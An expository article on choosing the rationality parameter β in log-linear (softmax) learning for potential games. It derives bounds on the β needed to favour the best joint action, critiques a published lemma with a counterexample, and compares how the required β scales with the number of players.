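# Choosing the rationality parameter in softmax (Boltzmann) learning: exploration, convergence to the best joint action, and learning time

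## What does the rationality parameter do?

Log-linear learning is a model of how players in a repeated game revise their actions. In each round, one randomly chosen player may change action while the others repeat theirs. That player calculates the payoff of each available action against the others' current actions, then picks one at random, with higher probability for actions with higher payoffs. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the choice favors those actions. Players often try low-payoff actions when β is small, but almost never when it is large.

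Economists use the model to study which conventions take hold in a population. Engineers use it to design how agents behave, as in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010), which applies a version of it to sensors that have to divide up an area among themselves. In both uses, β controls how often agents try a worse action. Occasional worse actions let a group move from a mediocre arrangement to a better one, but they also keep disrupting the better one once the group reaches it.

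### Potential games

The clearest results about β concern one class of games. Suppose N players each have A actions. One action for every player makes a joint action, and there are A^N of them (ten players with two actions each have 1,024). In a potential game a single function of the joint action, the potential Φ, captures everyone's incentives at once. Whenever one player switches and the others stay put, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Write Uᵢ for the payoff of player i and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others. Then for any two actions x and y,

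Uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(x, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(y, a₋ᵢ).

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, with payoffs from *Potential Games*, an MIT lecture by Yildiz (2024). Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, the column player's payoff and the potential.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 (Φ = 0) | 0, 6 (Φ = 1) |
| Row defects | 6, 0 (Φ = 1) | 1, 1 (Φ = 2) |

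Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so Φ can be the number of defectors. Only differences in Φ matter, so adding a constant to it changes nothing.

Some games have no potential. For example, the construction fails if the column player's payoff for mutual defection is raised from 1 to 2. Suppose that, starting from mutual cooperation, Row defects (a gain of 1), Column defects (a gain of 2), Row returns to cooperating (a loss of 1), and Column does the same (a loss of 1). The movers' net gain is 1, so a potential would have to rise by 1 over the loop. This is impossible because a potential depends only on the joint action, which is the same at the start and end. Yildiz's general test is that a game has a potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses cancel on every four-step loop of this kind.

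Many games have a potential. If all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is the potential. Congestion games also have one. In these games, a player's payoff from an option, such as a road, depends on how many others choose it.

A joint action with the highest potential Φ, called a potential maximiser, is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone. This is because a profitable switch would raise Φ above its maximum. But a game can have other Nash equilibria at lower peaks of Φ, where play gets stuck.

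### The softmax rule

When player i gets the chance to revise, the probability of choosing action x is

pᵢ(x) = exp(β Uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ_y exp(β Uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of that player's actions. Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax. Dividing the probabilities of two actions shows what β does: the odds of x over y are exp(β × the payoff difference). At β = 0 those odds are 1 and the player chooses uniformly at random. As β goes to infinity the odds in favour of the best action grow without limit, so the player always makes a best response and breaks ties at random. In between, the cost of a mistake matters. A player of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where cooperating costs 1, defects with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5.

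β appears in the formula only multiplied by a payoff, so its value means nothing without the payoff units. If the Prisoner's Dilemma is restated in cents instead of dollars, every payoff grows a hundredfold. A player with β = 1 then defects almost always, and only β = 0.01 restores the 0.73 probability of defecting. Adding a fixed amount to all of a player's payoffs has no effect at any β, because the amount cancels from the fraction. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so its values of β must be converted for use on another scale. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) leaves the scale open, and in its general bound on learning time β appears only multiplied by the difference between the highest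 and lowest potential.

The parameter β has different names in different fields. Maddux and colleagues use it to measure a player's rationality. Auletta and colleagues, who call the process logit dynamics, call β "inverse noise" or "inverse temperature". "Inverse temperature" comes from physics, where the same process applied to the Ising model of magnetism is called Glauber dynamics. Many authors use the reciprocal 1/β instead, written as a temperature T in Shamma and in most machine-learning work, and as a noise level η in Staudigl (2012), *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*. Low temperature, small noise and high rationality all mean a large β.

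The sign of the potential also varies. Auletta and colleagues define Φ so that it falls when a player gains, just as a physical system moves towards low energy. Their best joint action therefore has the lowest potential, and formulas taken from their paper need the sign of Φ flipped.

The economist Lawrence Blume introduced the rule into game theory in 1993 to study players who interact only with their neighbours. The idea that people choose randomly, with better options more likely, is much older; Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces it to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927. One way to justify the softmax form is to suppose that players maximise their payoff plus a random shock. If the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, this gives exactly the softmax formula, as Staudigl notes.

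Also in 1993, Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* studied players who best respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. It showed that when mistakes are very rare, a group will typically play one particular equilibrium almost all of the time. Economists call such an equilibrium stochastically stable. In that tradition, players usually make mistakes at the same rate however much payoff they lose, whereas under the softmax, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

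### Where play ends up in the long run

Under log-linear learning, the probabilities for the next joint action depend only on the current one, so the sequence of joint actions is a Markov chain. The softmax gives every action a positive probability, so play can get from any joint action to any other. A player may also redraw the same action, so play cannot lock into a fixed cycle. Such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over the joint actions that another round of play leaves unchanged. From any starting point, the probability that play is at a given joint action approaches its stationary probability, which is also the share of rounds play spends there in the long run.

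In a potential game the list has a simple formula, the Gibbs distribution:

μ(a) = exp(βΦ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βΦ(b)).

This is the softmax again, now over all A^N joint actions and with the potential Φ in place of the payoff. In the long run, players who each look only at their own payoffs play each joint action with the same probability as a single chooser applying the softmax to Φ over all joint actions.

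To prove it, take two joint actions a and b that differ only in what player i does. To go from a to b, chance must pick player i (probability 1/N), who must then draw the action that i plays in b. So

P(a→b) = (1/N) × exp(βUᵢ(b)) / S,

where S is the sum of exponentials over all of player i's actions. S depends only on what the other players are doing. They do the same thing in a and in b, so P(b→a) has the same S underneath. Dividing one by the other leaves

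P(a→b) / P(b→a) = exp(β[Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a)]) = exp(β[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]) = μ(b) / μ(a).

The second equality is the definition of the potential. Cross-multiplying gives μ(a)P(a→b) = μ(b)P(b→a), a condition called detailed balance, which means that in the long run play passes from a to b as often as from b to a. If a and b differ in two or more players' choices, both sides are zero because neither move can happen in a single round. Since the condition holds for every pair of joint actions, each joint action gains as much probability per round as it loses, so μ does not change from round to round.

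The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the game has a potential. Blume shows that the log-linear rule satisfies detailed balance if and only if a potential exists, and the proof uses the same four-step loops as the test above. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, play still has a long-run distribution, but the formula cannot give it because there is no Φ.

The other assumption is that the revising player can choose among all actions, since otherwise the two sums S need not match. Shamma gives an example of what can go wrong without it. Two players share a common payoff. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left, Middle or Right. Up gives 0, 0 and 9 across the three columns, and Down gives 10, −10 and −10, so the best joint action is Down–Left. Suppose Column can move only one step at a time. To get from Up–Right to Down–Left, Column must give up 9 by moving to Middle,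 then pass up 9 again by moving to Left instead of back to Right, for a total sacrifice of 18. The way back requires a sacrifice of only 10, when Row leaves Down. So at very large β the players spend nearly all their time at Up–Right. With engineering uses in mind, Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, designed slight variants of the rule under which only potential maximisers remain stochastically stable, even when the available actions change over time, players revise simultaneously or players have limited information.

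### The highest potential and the highest total payoff

A large β favours the potential maximiser, which does not always give the players the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximiser is mutual defection, which gives the two players 2 in total, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation.

The stag hunt is subtler because both candidates are equilibria. Two players each decide whether to attempt a joint task that succeeds only if both take part. In the version used in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026), taking part lowers a player's payoff by θ, the difficulty of the task, and success raises each player's payoff by 1. With θ = 0.6, the payoffs and the potential are as follows.

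| | Other takes part | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Take part | 0.4, 0.4 (Φ = 0.4) | −0.6, 0 (Φ = 0) |
| Stay out | 0, −0.6 (Φ = 0) | 0, 0 (Φ = 0.6) |

Both players would prefer the joint effort, but the potential is higher when both stay out, because potential depends on how much a player loses by switching alone. That loss is 0.6 when both stay out and 0.4 when both join the effort. Under the Gibbs formula, the long-run probability of the joint effort is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.12 at β = 10 and 0.02 at β = 20, so players with a high rationality parameter cooperate less.

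Game theorists call the safe outcome risk-dominant because staying out is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out. Blume notes that in two-by-two coordination games the potential maximiser is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that models with fixed mistake rates select the same one. Wang and colleagues extend the point to players on any connected network. The potential is highest when everyone takes part if θ is below 1/2, and when nobody does if θ is above 1/2, although everyone would benefit from the joint effort for any θ below 1.

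A designer who chooses the payoffs can avoid the mismatch between the potential and total welfare. In coverage problems, where players spread out over locations, Maddux and colleagues point out that setting each player's payoff to its marginal contribution makes the potential maximiser the best covering. Someone modelling drivers or consumers cannot choose the payoffs. The paper calls a potential maximiser an "efficient Nash equilibrium", but this term fits only where the potential and total welfare rise together.

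### A two-by-two game

The effect of β on the long run is easiest to see in a game where potential and welfare agree. Two players each choose A or B. Both receive 1 if they both choose A, 0.8 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The common payoff is the potential, so the long-run probability of (A,A) is

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(0.8β) + 2),

where the 2 comes from the two mismatched joint actions, each with weight exp(0) = 1.

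| β | Both choose A | Both choose B | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

Mismatches are almost gone by β = 5, because a mismatch lowers the players' payoff by at least 0.8. Strongly favoring (A,A) over (B,B) takes a much larger β, because their payoffs differ by only 0.2. The odds of (A,A) over (B,B) are exp(0.2β), which is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 5 and 55 to 1 at β = 20. This difference of 0.2 is the suboptimality gap Δ, and it largely determines how large β has to be.

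If each revising player made mistakes with the same small probability, however much payoff they lost, play would spend equal time at (A,A) and (B,B), because one mistake is enough to upset either match. The softmax favours (A,A) because a player who abandons it loses a payoff of 1, compared with 0.8 for abandoning (B,B).

All these figures describe long-run play, which may take many rounds to reach. The usual measure of this delay is the mixing time, the number of rounds until the distribution of play is within a chosen tolerance of the stationary distribution from any starting point. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Auletta and colleagues use the common tolerance of 1/4. In the two-by-two game at β = 0, the distance is below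 0.01 after six rounds, because little more is needed than for each player to get a turn to redraw.

At β = 20, by contrast, players who start at (B,B) leave it only about once in nine million rounds, because the player whose turn it is must choose A while the other still plays B, which lowers that player's payoff by 0.8. The 0.98 in the table is correct, but these players could play for years before leaving (B,B). As Blume put it, "For economic analysis the long run may be too long". The following sections cover how large β must be to favor the best joint action, and then how long learning takes.

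## How large must the parameter be for the best joint action to prevail?

In the two-by-two game, players at β = 5 almost never mismatch, but they still spend 27% of rounds at (B,B). How much larger β must be depends on how success is measured. One measure is the miss probability, the long-run share of rounds in which the joint action does not maximise the potential. Another is the expected shortfall, the difference between the highest potential and the long-run average potential. A joint action whose potential is just below the highest counts fully as a miss but adds little to the shortfall. Both measures describe play after it has settled into the Gibbs distribution.

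Both also fall steadily as β rises. Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of the maximiser a* rises strictly with β in stag hunts on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours. Their argument works in any potential game. The derivative of μ(a*) with respect to β is

μ(a*) × (Φ(a*) − average potential),

which is positive unless all joint actions have the same potential. Similarly, the average potential rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the potential. So each target has a smallest β that meets it, and every larger β meets it too.

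### What the gap guarantees

Write M for the number of joint actions, Φ* for the highest potential, and g(a) = Φ* − Φ(a) for the distance of joint action a below the top. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs formula by exp(βΦ*) gives

μ(a) = exp(−βg(a)) / Σ_b exp(−βg(b)).

A maximiser has g = 0 and adds 1 to the sum, so the denominator is at least 1. Every other joint action lies at least Δ below the top, so its probability is at most exp(−βΔ). There are fewer than M such joint actions, and therefore

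miss probability ≤ M exp(−βΔ).

Setting β = log(M/δ)/Δ, where log is the natural logarithm, keeps the miss probability below δ. The gap matters more than the size of the game, because halving Δ doubles β, while doubling M adds only 0.69/Δ.

The shortfall needs one more step. A joint action at distance g adds at most g exp(−βg) to it, because a larger g means a bigger loss that happens less often. The product rises with g until g = 1/β and falls after that. If β is at least 1/Δ, every joint action other than a maximiser is already past the peak, so none adds more than Δ exp(−βΔ). This gives

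expected shortfall ≤ MΔ exp(−βΔ), provided β ≥ 1/Δ.

A shortfall of at most ε then follows from β = log(MΔ/ε)/Δ, or from 1/Δ if that is larger.

In the two-by-two game, M = 4 and Δ = 0.2, so the first bound guarantees (A,A) in 95% of rounds at β = log(80)/0.2, or about 22. By the Gibbs formula, 14.7 is enough. The bound is higher than necessary because it is calculated as if all three inferior joint actions were 0.2 below the best one, but the two mismatches are 1 below.

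### A game in which the gap bound is exact

The excess caution disappears if all the inferior joint actions really do lie Δ below the top. Imagine a combination lock with one dial per player. Everyone receives 1 if all the dials are right and 1 − Δ otherwise. The common payoff is the potential, and there is one maximiser with M − 1 joint actions exactly Δ below it. The odds of a miss are (M − 1) exp(−βΔ), so keeping the miss probability at or below δ requires

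β ≥ log((M − 1)(1 − δ)/δ) / Δ.

The same β is enough in every other game with M joint actions and a gap of at least Δ, because lowering an inferior joint action's value, or raising it to equal the best, only reduces the odds of not playing a best joint action. Someone who knows only M and Δ therefore cannot safely choose a smaller β. The simpler formula log(M/δ)/Δ gives a slightly larger β. With M = 100, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 76.0 instead of 75.4.

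For the shortfall, each miss in the lock costs exactly Δ. A target ε smaller than Δ allows a miss probability of ε/Δ, which requires

β ≥ log((M − 1)(Δ − ε)/ε) / Δ.

If ε is Δ or more, the lock meets the target at any β, including zero. When the gap is tiny, aiming for the exact maximiser can require a very large β for almost no benefit. With M = 100 and a gap of 0.001, for example, players need β of about 7,500 to hold the right combination in 95% of rounds, but players who turn the dials at random lose less than 0.001 per round on average.

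### A bound that does not need the gap

A designer often does not know Δ. A second bound on the shortfall avoids it by using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) log μ(a).

Entropy is zero when one joint action is certain and reaches its maximum, log M, when all M are equally likely. Write Z for the sum in the denominator of the Gibbs formula, Σ_b exp(βΦ(b)). Taking logarithms of the formula gives log μ(a) = βΦ(a) − log Z, and averaging over μ gives

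H(μ) = log Z − β × (average potential).

The sum Z contains the term exp(βΦ*), so log Z is at least βΦ*. Hence β times the shortfall is at most H(μ), which is at most log M, and

expected shortfall ≤ (log M)/β.

Setting β = (log M)/ε guarantees a shortfall of at most ε, whatever the gap. This bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/β, while the gap bound shrinks exponentially in β, so a known and sizeable gap usually allows a smaller β.

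The lock shows how loose the entropy bound is. At a fixed β, its shortfall is largest at an intermediate gap, because a small gap makes each miss minor and a large gap makes misses rare. This largest shortfall is 2.63/β with M = 100 and 10.5/β with a million joint actions, and no other game with the same M has a larger one at that β. The entropy bound gives 4.6/β and 13.8/β, so it overstates the required β by 75% for M = 100 and by about a third for a million joint actions. A tighter bound could improve these constants, but the required β would still grow logarithmically with M.

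The same logarithm appears in computer science, where the softmax is called the "exponential mechanism". Researchers there want a rule that usually picks a good option but does not change its choice abruptly when the payoffs change slightly. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) gives a lower bound for any rule that picks among d options with an expected shortfall of at most ε. For some pair of payoff lists, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rule's two sets of choice probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, must be at least (log d − 2)/(4ε) per unit of difference in payoffs. For a softmax this value never exceeds 2β, so β must be at least (log d − 2)/(8ε).

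Whether other rules can avoid the logarithmic factor depends on how one measures the abruptness of changes in choice probabilities. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) studies lotteries that select k of n candidates, with a limit L on how fast the selection probabilities may change. A lottery based on clipped linear scores has a worst-case loss of order k/L, while the bound for softmax is of order k log(n)/L. Players in log-linear learning cannot switch to such a lottery over joint actions, because the Gibbs distribution results from their separate softmax choices.

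### The formula of Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour

Maddux and colleagues combine the gap and the accuracy in a single rule, with β of order log(M/ε)/max(ε, Δ). The exact version is Lemma 4 of their revised preprint, which preceded a 2026 journal version with Catic as an additional author. Suppose the potential lies between 0 and 1, and write M_ε for the number of joint actions within ε of the top, including the maximisers. According to the lemma, the expected shortfall is at most ε whenever

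β ≥ log((M − M_ε)(1 − ε)/(ε M_ε)) / max(ε, Δ).

The proof keeps only the maximisers' contribution to the average potential. Since no potential is negative, the average is at least Φ* times the probability of being at a maximiser. If there are M* maximisers, that probability is at least

M* / (M_ε + (M − M_ε) exp(−β max(ε, Δ))).

In the denominator, every joint action within ε of the top has weight 1, as if it were a maximiser, and the rest have their largest possible weight. (The preprint has min(ε, Δ) in the exponent, but the argument requires the maximum, which is valid because the remaining joint actions are both more than ε and at least Δ below the top.) The proof is complete if this ratio is at least 1 − ε.

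When ε is smaller than Δ, only the maximisers have values within ε of the maximum, so M_ε equals M* and the ratio is exactly 1 − ε at the prescribed β.

When ε is Δ or larger, M_ε also includes joint actions that are not maximisers, and the ratio stays below M*/M_ε however large β becomes. With one maximiser and nine other joint actions within ε, the ratio cannot exceed 0.1. The preprint's derivation omits this limit because one line replaces M_ε with M*, which is correct only when they are equal.

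The lemma's conclusion is false in some games, so no other proof could establish it. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are a million joint actions. One is the maximiser, half of the others lie 0.1 below it, and the other half lie 0.146 below it. Then Δ = 0.1 and M_ε is about half of M. The large counts cancel in the formula, which gives β = 10 log 9, or about 22.

At β = 22, a joint action 0.1 below the top has a weight of 0.111 and one 0.146 below has a weight of 0.040, relative to the maximiser's weight of 1. There are half a million of each, so the maximiser's share of play is negligible. Play is 0.1 below the top in about 73% of rounds and 0.146 below in about 27%, so the average shortfall is 0.112, above the promised 0.1. The excess is small, but removing it takes a β of about 85, nearly four times the prescribed value, because every inferior joint action falls short by at least 0.1 and the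 average can drop to 0.1 only once the maximiser has a noticeable share of play.

The entropy bound repairs the rule. It gives β = log(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138, which is more than this game needs but is safe in every game of that size. It also rescues the simpler formula, log(M/ε)/max(ε, Δ):

- If ε is at least Δ, the formula gives log(M/ε)/ε. This is larger than (log M)/ε because ε is below 1, so the entropy bound applies.
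- If ε is smaller than Δ, the gap bound keeps the miss probability at or below ε, and a miss costs at most 1 on this payoff scale.

The order of magnitude in the paper's Theorem 3, which bounds learning time, therefore survives.

There is also a sound way to benefit from a large number of near-optimal joint actions. Suppose K of them lie within a distance η of the top. Then Z is at least K exp(β(Φ* − η)), and the steps of the entropy argument give

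expected shortfall ≤ η + log(M/K)/β.

Setting β = 2 log(M/K)/ε is enough when η = ε/2. If a tenth of all joint actions lie within ε/2 of the top, this is 4.6/ε for any M, whereas the plain entropy bound gives 13.8/ε for a million joint actions. The refinement does not lower the β required in the test game, because its near-optimal joint actions each lose 0.1, which is the entire permitted loss.

### An example with 100 joint actions

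Suppose two players have ten actions each, the gap is 0.1, and the target is a shortfall of 0.05. Each method gives a different β.

| Method | Calculation | β |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound | log(100)/0.05 | 92 |
| Lemma 4 | log(99 × 0.95/0.05)/0.1 | 75 |
| Gap bound on the shortfall | log(100 × 0.1/0.05)/0.1 | 53 |
| Exact value for the lock | log(99 × 0.05/0.05)/0.1 | 46 |

Here ε is smaller than Δ, so Lemma 4 is valid. It requires β = 75 because its proof treats every miss as losing the entire potential, although the most common misses lose about 0.1. This is exactly the β at which players of the lock hold the right combination in 95% of rounds. At β = 46 they meet the shortfall target but have the wrong combination half the time, losing 0.1 in each of those rounds. Someone who needs the best joint action itself should therefore use β = 75.

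Most games need a smaller β than the lock. In one such game, the gap is still 0.1, but only one joint action is that close to the best, and the payoffs of the other 98 are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 below the best. Maddux and colleagues simulate random games of this kind, with a common payoff of 1 at one joint action, 1 − Δ at another and random lower payoffs elsewhere. For the evenly spread game, the Gibbs formula gives the smallest β that meets each standard.

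| Where the 99 inferior joint actions lie | β for a shortfall of 0.05 | β for the best joint action in 95% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 below the top | 46 | 75 |
| One 0.1 below, 98 spread evenly down to 1 below | 23 | 42 |

In the spread-out game at β = 23, the best joint action has a weight of 1, the runner-up has 0.10, and the other 98 joint actions have only 0.47 combined, so the players choose the best joint action about 63% of the time.

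For the simulations, Maddux and colleagues set β with the formula in their theorem. The formula sets a long-run error target of ε/2 and leaves the other ε/2 for the error from stopping after finitely many rounds. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it gives a β of about 90, although about 30 would meet the same long-run target in a typical game of this kind. The larger value can make learning much slower, because learning time can grow exponentially with β.

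### Counting the near-optimal joint actions

The two games in the table have the same M and the same Δ, yet one needs nearly twice the β of the other. The difference is in how many joint actions lie close to the top. Suppose there is one maximiser and n(g) other joint actions within distance g of it. Each of these adds at least exp(−βg) to the odds of a miss, so a miss probability of at most δ requires

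β ≥ (log n(g) + log((1 − δ)/δ)) / g

for every distance g. In the lock, the condition at g = Δ is the exact requirement. In the spread-out game, with δ = 0.05, the condition is strictest at a distance of about 0.12, where it gives 34, compared with the true value of 42.

Under this condition, the required β rises with the number of rivals and falls as they get further below the top. For the best joint action to be played in 95% of rounds against a single rival 0.1 below the top, β must be about 29. Against 99 rivals at that distance it must be about 75, so more than half of the required β comes from the number of rivals. If all 99 are instead 0.25 below the top, β must be about 30, close to the value for the single rival at 0.1.

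Near-optimal joint actions make it harder for the maximiser to dominate, since each takes a share of play. But if their values are close enough to the maximum, they make a small shortfall easier to achieve, because playing them loses little value and a small β can be enough. Dividing by M_ε in Lemma 4 accounts for this second effect even when these joint actions are right at the edge of the tolerance.

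Wang and colleagues count joint actions to bound the smallest β that gives the maximiser a probability of at least 1 − δ. In their stag hunt, each agent has K neighbours and θ is the difficulty of the task. Take θ below 1/2, so that the maximiser is the joint action in which everyone takes part. Measured from the joint action in which nobody takes part, the potential with m participants is at most mK(1/2 − θ). The number of joint actions with m participants is the binomial coefficient "N choose m", and the binomial theorem adds up their weights. The result is

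μ(a*) ≥ [1 / (1 + exp(−βK(1/2 − θ)))]^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that N independent agents would all take part if each did so with the probability in brackets. For small δ, solving for β gives approximately log(N/δ) / (K(1/2 − θ)). This bound is inversely proportional to K, so Wang and colleagues conclude that better-connected agents can coordinate with less rationality. The formula gives only an upper bound on the smallest β needed, so that β itself may not fall in proportion to 1/K, but they also prove that more connections raise the probability of coordination at any given β.

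Their plots use 14 agents and θ = 0.3. With four neighbours each and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a β of 7.0. The gap bound is tighter here, at 4.5, because the potential falls by 2.8 when one agent drops out and everyone else takes part, much more than the 0.8 per absent agent used in the formula. The true requirement is about 2.0. Counting just the 14 joint actions in which a single agent drops out gives log(14 × 19)/2.8, which is also about 2.0, so the other 16,369 inferior joint actions hardly affect the answer.

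## How does the required value grow with the number of players?

Each extra player multiplies the number of joint actions by A. Ten players with four actions each have about a million joint actions, and 20 players have about a trillion. The required β depends only on the logarithm of this number, so it grows far more slowly, at a rate that depends on the structure of the potential.

### Games with no known structure

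Substituting M = A^N into the gap bound gives

β = log(A^N/δ)/Δ = (N log A + log(1/δ)) / Δ,

which is linear in N. With four actions and a gap of 0.1, each extra player adds about 14 to β. Ten players need a β of about 169 to keep the miss probability at 5%, and 100 players need about 1,416. The entropy bound is linear in N too, at (N log A)/ε, and so is the rule of Maddux and colleagues.

The combination lock shows that no better general formula is possible. With ten dials of four positions each, it requires a β of exactly 168. One wrong dial lowers the players' payoffs as much as ten wrong dials, so they cannot tell from their payoffs that they are getting closer. Most games are less demanding, and two features in particular can lower the required β.

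### Interchangeable players

If a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as for drivers who all choose among the same routes, then the potential depends only on how many players choose each action. Ten players with four actions have just 286 possible sets of counts. In general there are at most (N+1)^(A−1), because the counts for A − 1 actions determine the last one. The logarithm of this number grows like A log N instead of N log A, which suggests a much smaller β should be enough.

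Ordinary log-linear learning does not achieve this reduction, because many joint actions can share the same counts. With 100 players and two actions, only one joint action puts everyone on the first action, but about 10^29 joint actions split the players evenly. The long-run probability of a set of counts x is proportional to exp(βΦ(x)) multiplied by the number of joint actions with those counts. Shah and Shin (2010) show in *Dynamics in Congestion Games* that, for a potential between 0 and 1, if β grows more slowly than N, the number of joint actions outweighs the potential and a large population ends up spread evenly over the actions, whatever the payoffs.

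For example, let the potential be the share of players who choose action 1 rather than action 2. With 100 players, each gains only 0.01 from choosing action 1. At β = 20, a player revising its action therefore picks action 1 with probability 0.55, and in the long run only 55% of players choose it.

Shah and Shin's remedy changes how often each player revises. In their continuous-time version of ordinary log-linear learning, all players revise at random moments at the same average rate. In the modified version, a player revises at rate α/z, where z is the share of players currently using the same action and α sets the overall pace. Players on rare actions therefore revise more often. (Maddux and colleagues at one point describe α/z as the average wait between revisions, which would have the opposite effect.) The Nz users of an action now revise at a total rate of Nz × α/z = αN, however many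 of them there are. In discrete rounds, this amounts to drawing one of the A actions at random and letting one of its users revise, or doing nothing if it has no users.

This change removes the unwanted factor. Take two sets of counts, x and y, that differ because one player has moved from action i to action j. Play goes from x to y if action i is drawn, with probability 1/A, and the reviser then chooses j, with probability exp(βΦ(y))/S. It goes back if action j is drawn, also with probability 1/A, and the reviser chooses i, with probability exp(βΦ(x))/S. The sum S is the same in both directions because the other N − 1 players have not moved. Detailed balance therefore holds with probabilities proportional to exp(βΦ(x)) alone. Under ordinary revision, the shares of players using i and j replace the two factors of 1/A. These shares generally differ, which brings the number of joint actions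 back into the formula.

In the example with 100 players, the modified rule draws the two actions equally often. A reviser still chooses action 1 only 55% of the time, but this slight preference now moves the population steadily towards action 1. In the long run, 95.5% of the players play action 1 on average. Ordinary revision would need a β of about 305, instead of 20, to match this.

With the modified rule, the gap bound holds with the number of sets of counts in place of M:

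β = ((A − 1) log(N + 1) + log(1/δ)) / Δ.

For ten players, four actions, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives β = 102, or 87 with the exact number of sets of counts, 286. Corollary 15 of Maddux and colleagues has the same dependence on N, with β of order log(N^A/ε)/max(ε, Δ). Its proof reuses the faulty step of their Lemma 4, so the proof also fails when ε is Δ or larger. The entropy bound again repairs it, with β equal to 1/ε times the logarithm of the number of sets of counts.

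These formulas treat Δ as fixed, but in many games with interchangeable players it shrinks as N grows. If the potential changes smoothly with the share of players choosing each action, one player's move changes the potential by an amount of order 1/N, so Δ is at most of that order. β must then grow at least in proportion to N for the exact maximiser to dominate, even under the modified rule.

A small shortfall is much easier to achieve. Suppose that the potential changes by at most λ times the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. Shah and Shin's Lemma 6 then guarantees a long-run shortfall of at most ε if

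β ≥ (2(A − 1)/ε) log(4Aλ/ε),

provided that λ is at least ε/2. The number of players does not appear. The reason is the one behind the refined entropy bound, η + log(M/K)/β. Here M is the number of sets of counts and K is the number within η of the top. Both grow like N^(A−1), so their ratio stays bounded. The constants are large, though. With four actions, λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 692, while the entropy bound for ten players gives 113. The formula without N gives the smaller β only above about 186,000 players.

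Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, extend the method to games with several groups of players, where players are interchangeable only within their group. Each player's revision rate depends on how many members of their group use the player's current action. The β that their theorem prescribes grows with the number of groups but not with the number of players.

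In one example, seven players choose between resources 1 and 2, and seven others choose between resources 2 and 3. Total welfare, which is also the potential, peaks at 35 when the first group is on resource 1 and the second on resource 2. The next best value is 34, when one player from each group has switched. This can happen through 49 joint actions, but all of them give the same count of players from each group on each resource. To average 98% of the maximum welfare in the long run, ordinary log-linear learning needs a β of 3.77, and the modified rule needs 1.28.

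### Games in which every mistake costs something

The other helpful feature is a potential that falls further with each additional player who chooses wrongly. The simplest case is a sum of separate terms, one for each player:

Φ(a) = φ₁(a₁) + … + φ_N(a_N).

The exponential of a sum is a product, so in the long run the players' actions are statistically independent. If every player's best action beats the alternatives by at least d, each player is on it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + (A − 1) exp(−βd)). The probability that all N players are on their best actions is therefore at least

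[1 + (A − 1) exp(−βd)]^(−N) ≥ 1 − N(A − 1) exp(−βd).

Setting the subtracted term equal to δ gives

β = log(N(A − 1)/δ) / d.

For ten players with four actions each, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives β = 64, compared with 169 from the general formula. The number of players now appears only inside the logarithm. It cannot disappear, because there are N(A − 1) joint actions in which exactly one player deviates from the best joint action. If each of these falls short of the best joint action by exactly d, the counting condition from the previous section requires a β of at least 63.5 in this example.

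The same result holds when the terms are not separate, provided that a joint action in which m players deviate from the maximiser always loses at least m × d. There are "N choose m" times (A − 1)^m such joint actions, and summing their weights over m with the binomial theorem gives the same product as above. Many games with local interactions satisfy this condition, because a mistake causes some loss among the player's neighbours whatever happens elsewhere.

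The value of d must account for players who deviate together. In the two-by-two game, if only one player switches from (A,A) to B, that player loses 1, but if both switch, they lose only 0.2 in total, or 0.1 each. So d is 0.1, and the formula gives a β of 37, which is worse than the 22 from the gap bound. The formula does better than the gap bound only with more players.

The table gives the β that keeps the miss probability at 5% in each case, with four actions per player and Δ or d equal to 0.1.

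| Players | No known structure | Interchangeable, modified revision | Each mistake costs at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 169 | 87 | 64 |
| 100 | 1,416 | 151 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 13,893 | 219 | 110 |

### The scale of the potential

The last column assumes that the potential can keep growing as players join. Papers that restrict the potential to between 0 and 1 use different units, so their formulas can appear to contradict that column.

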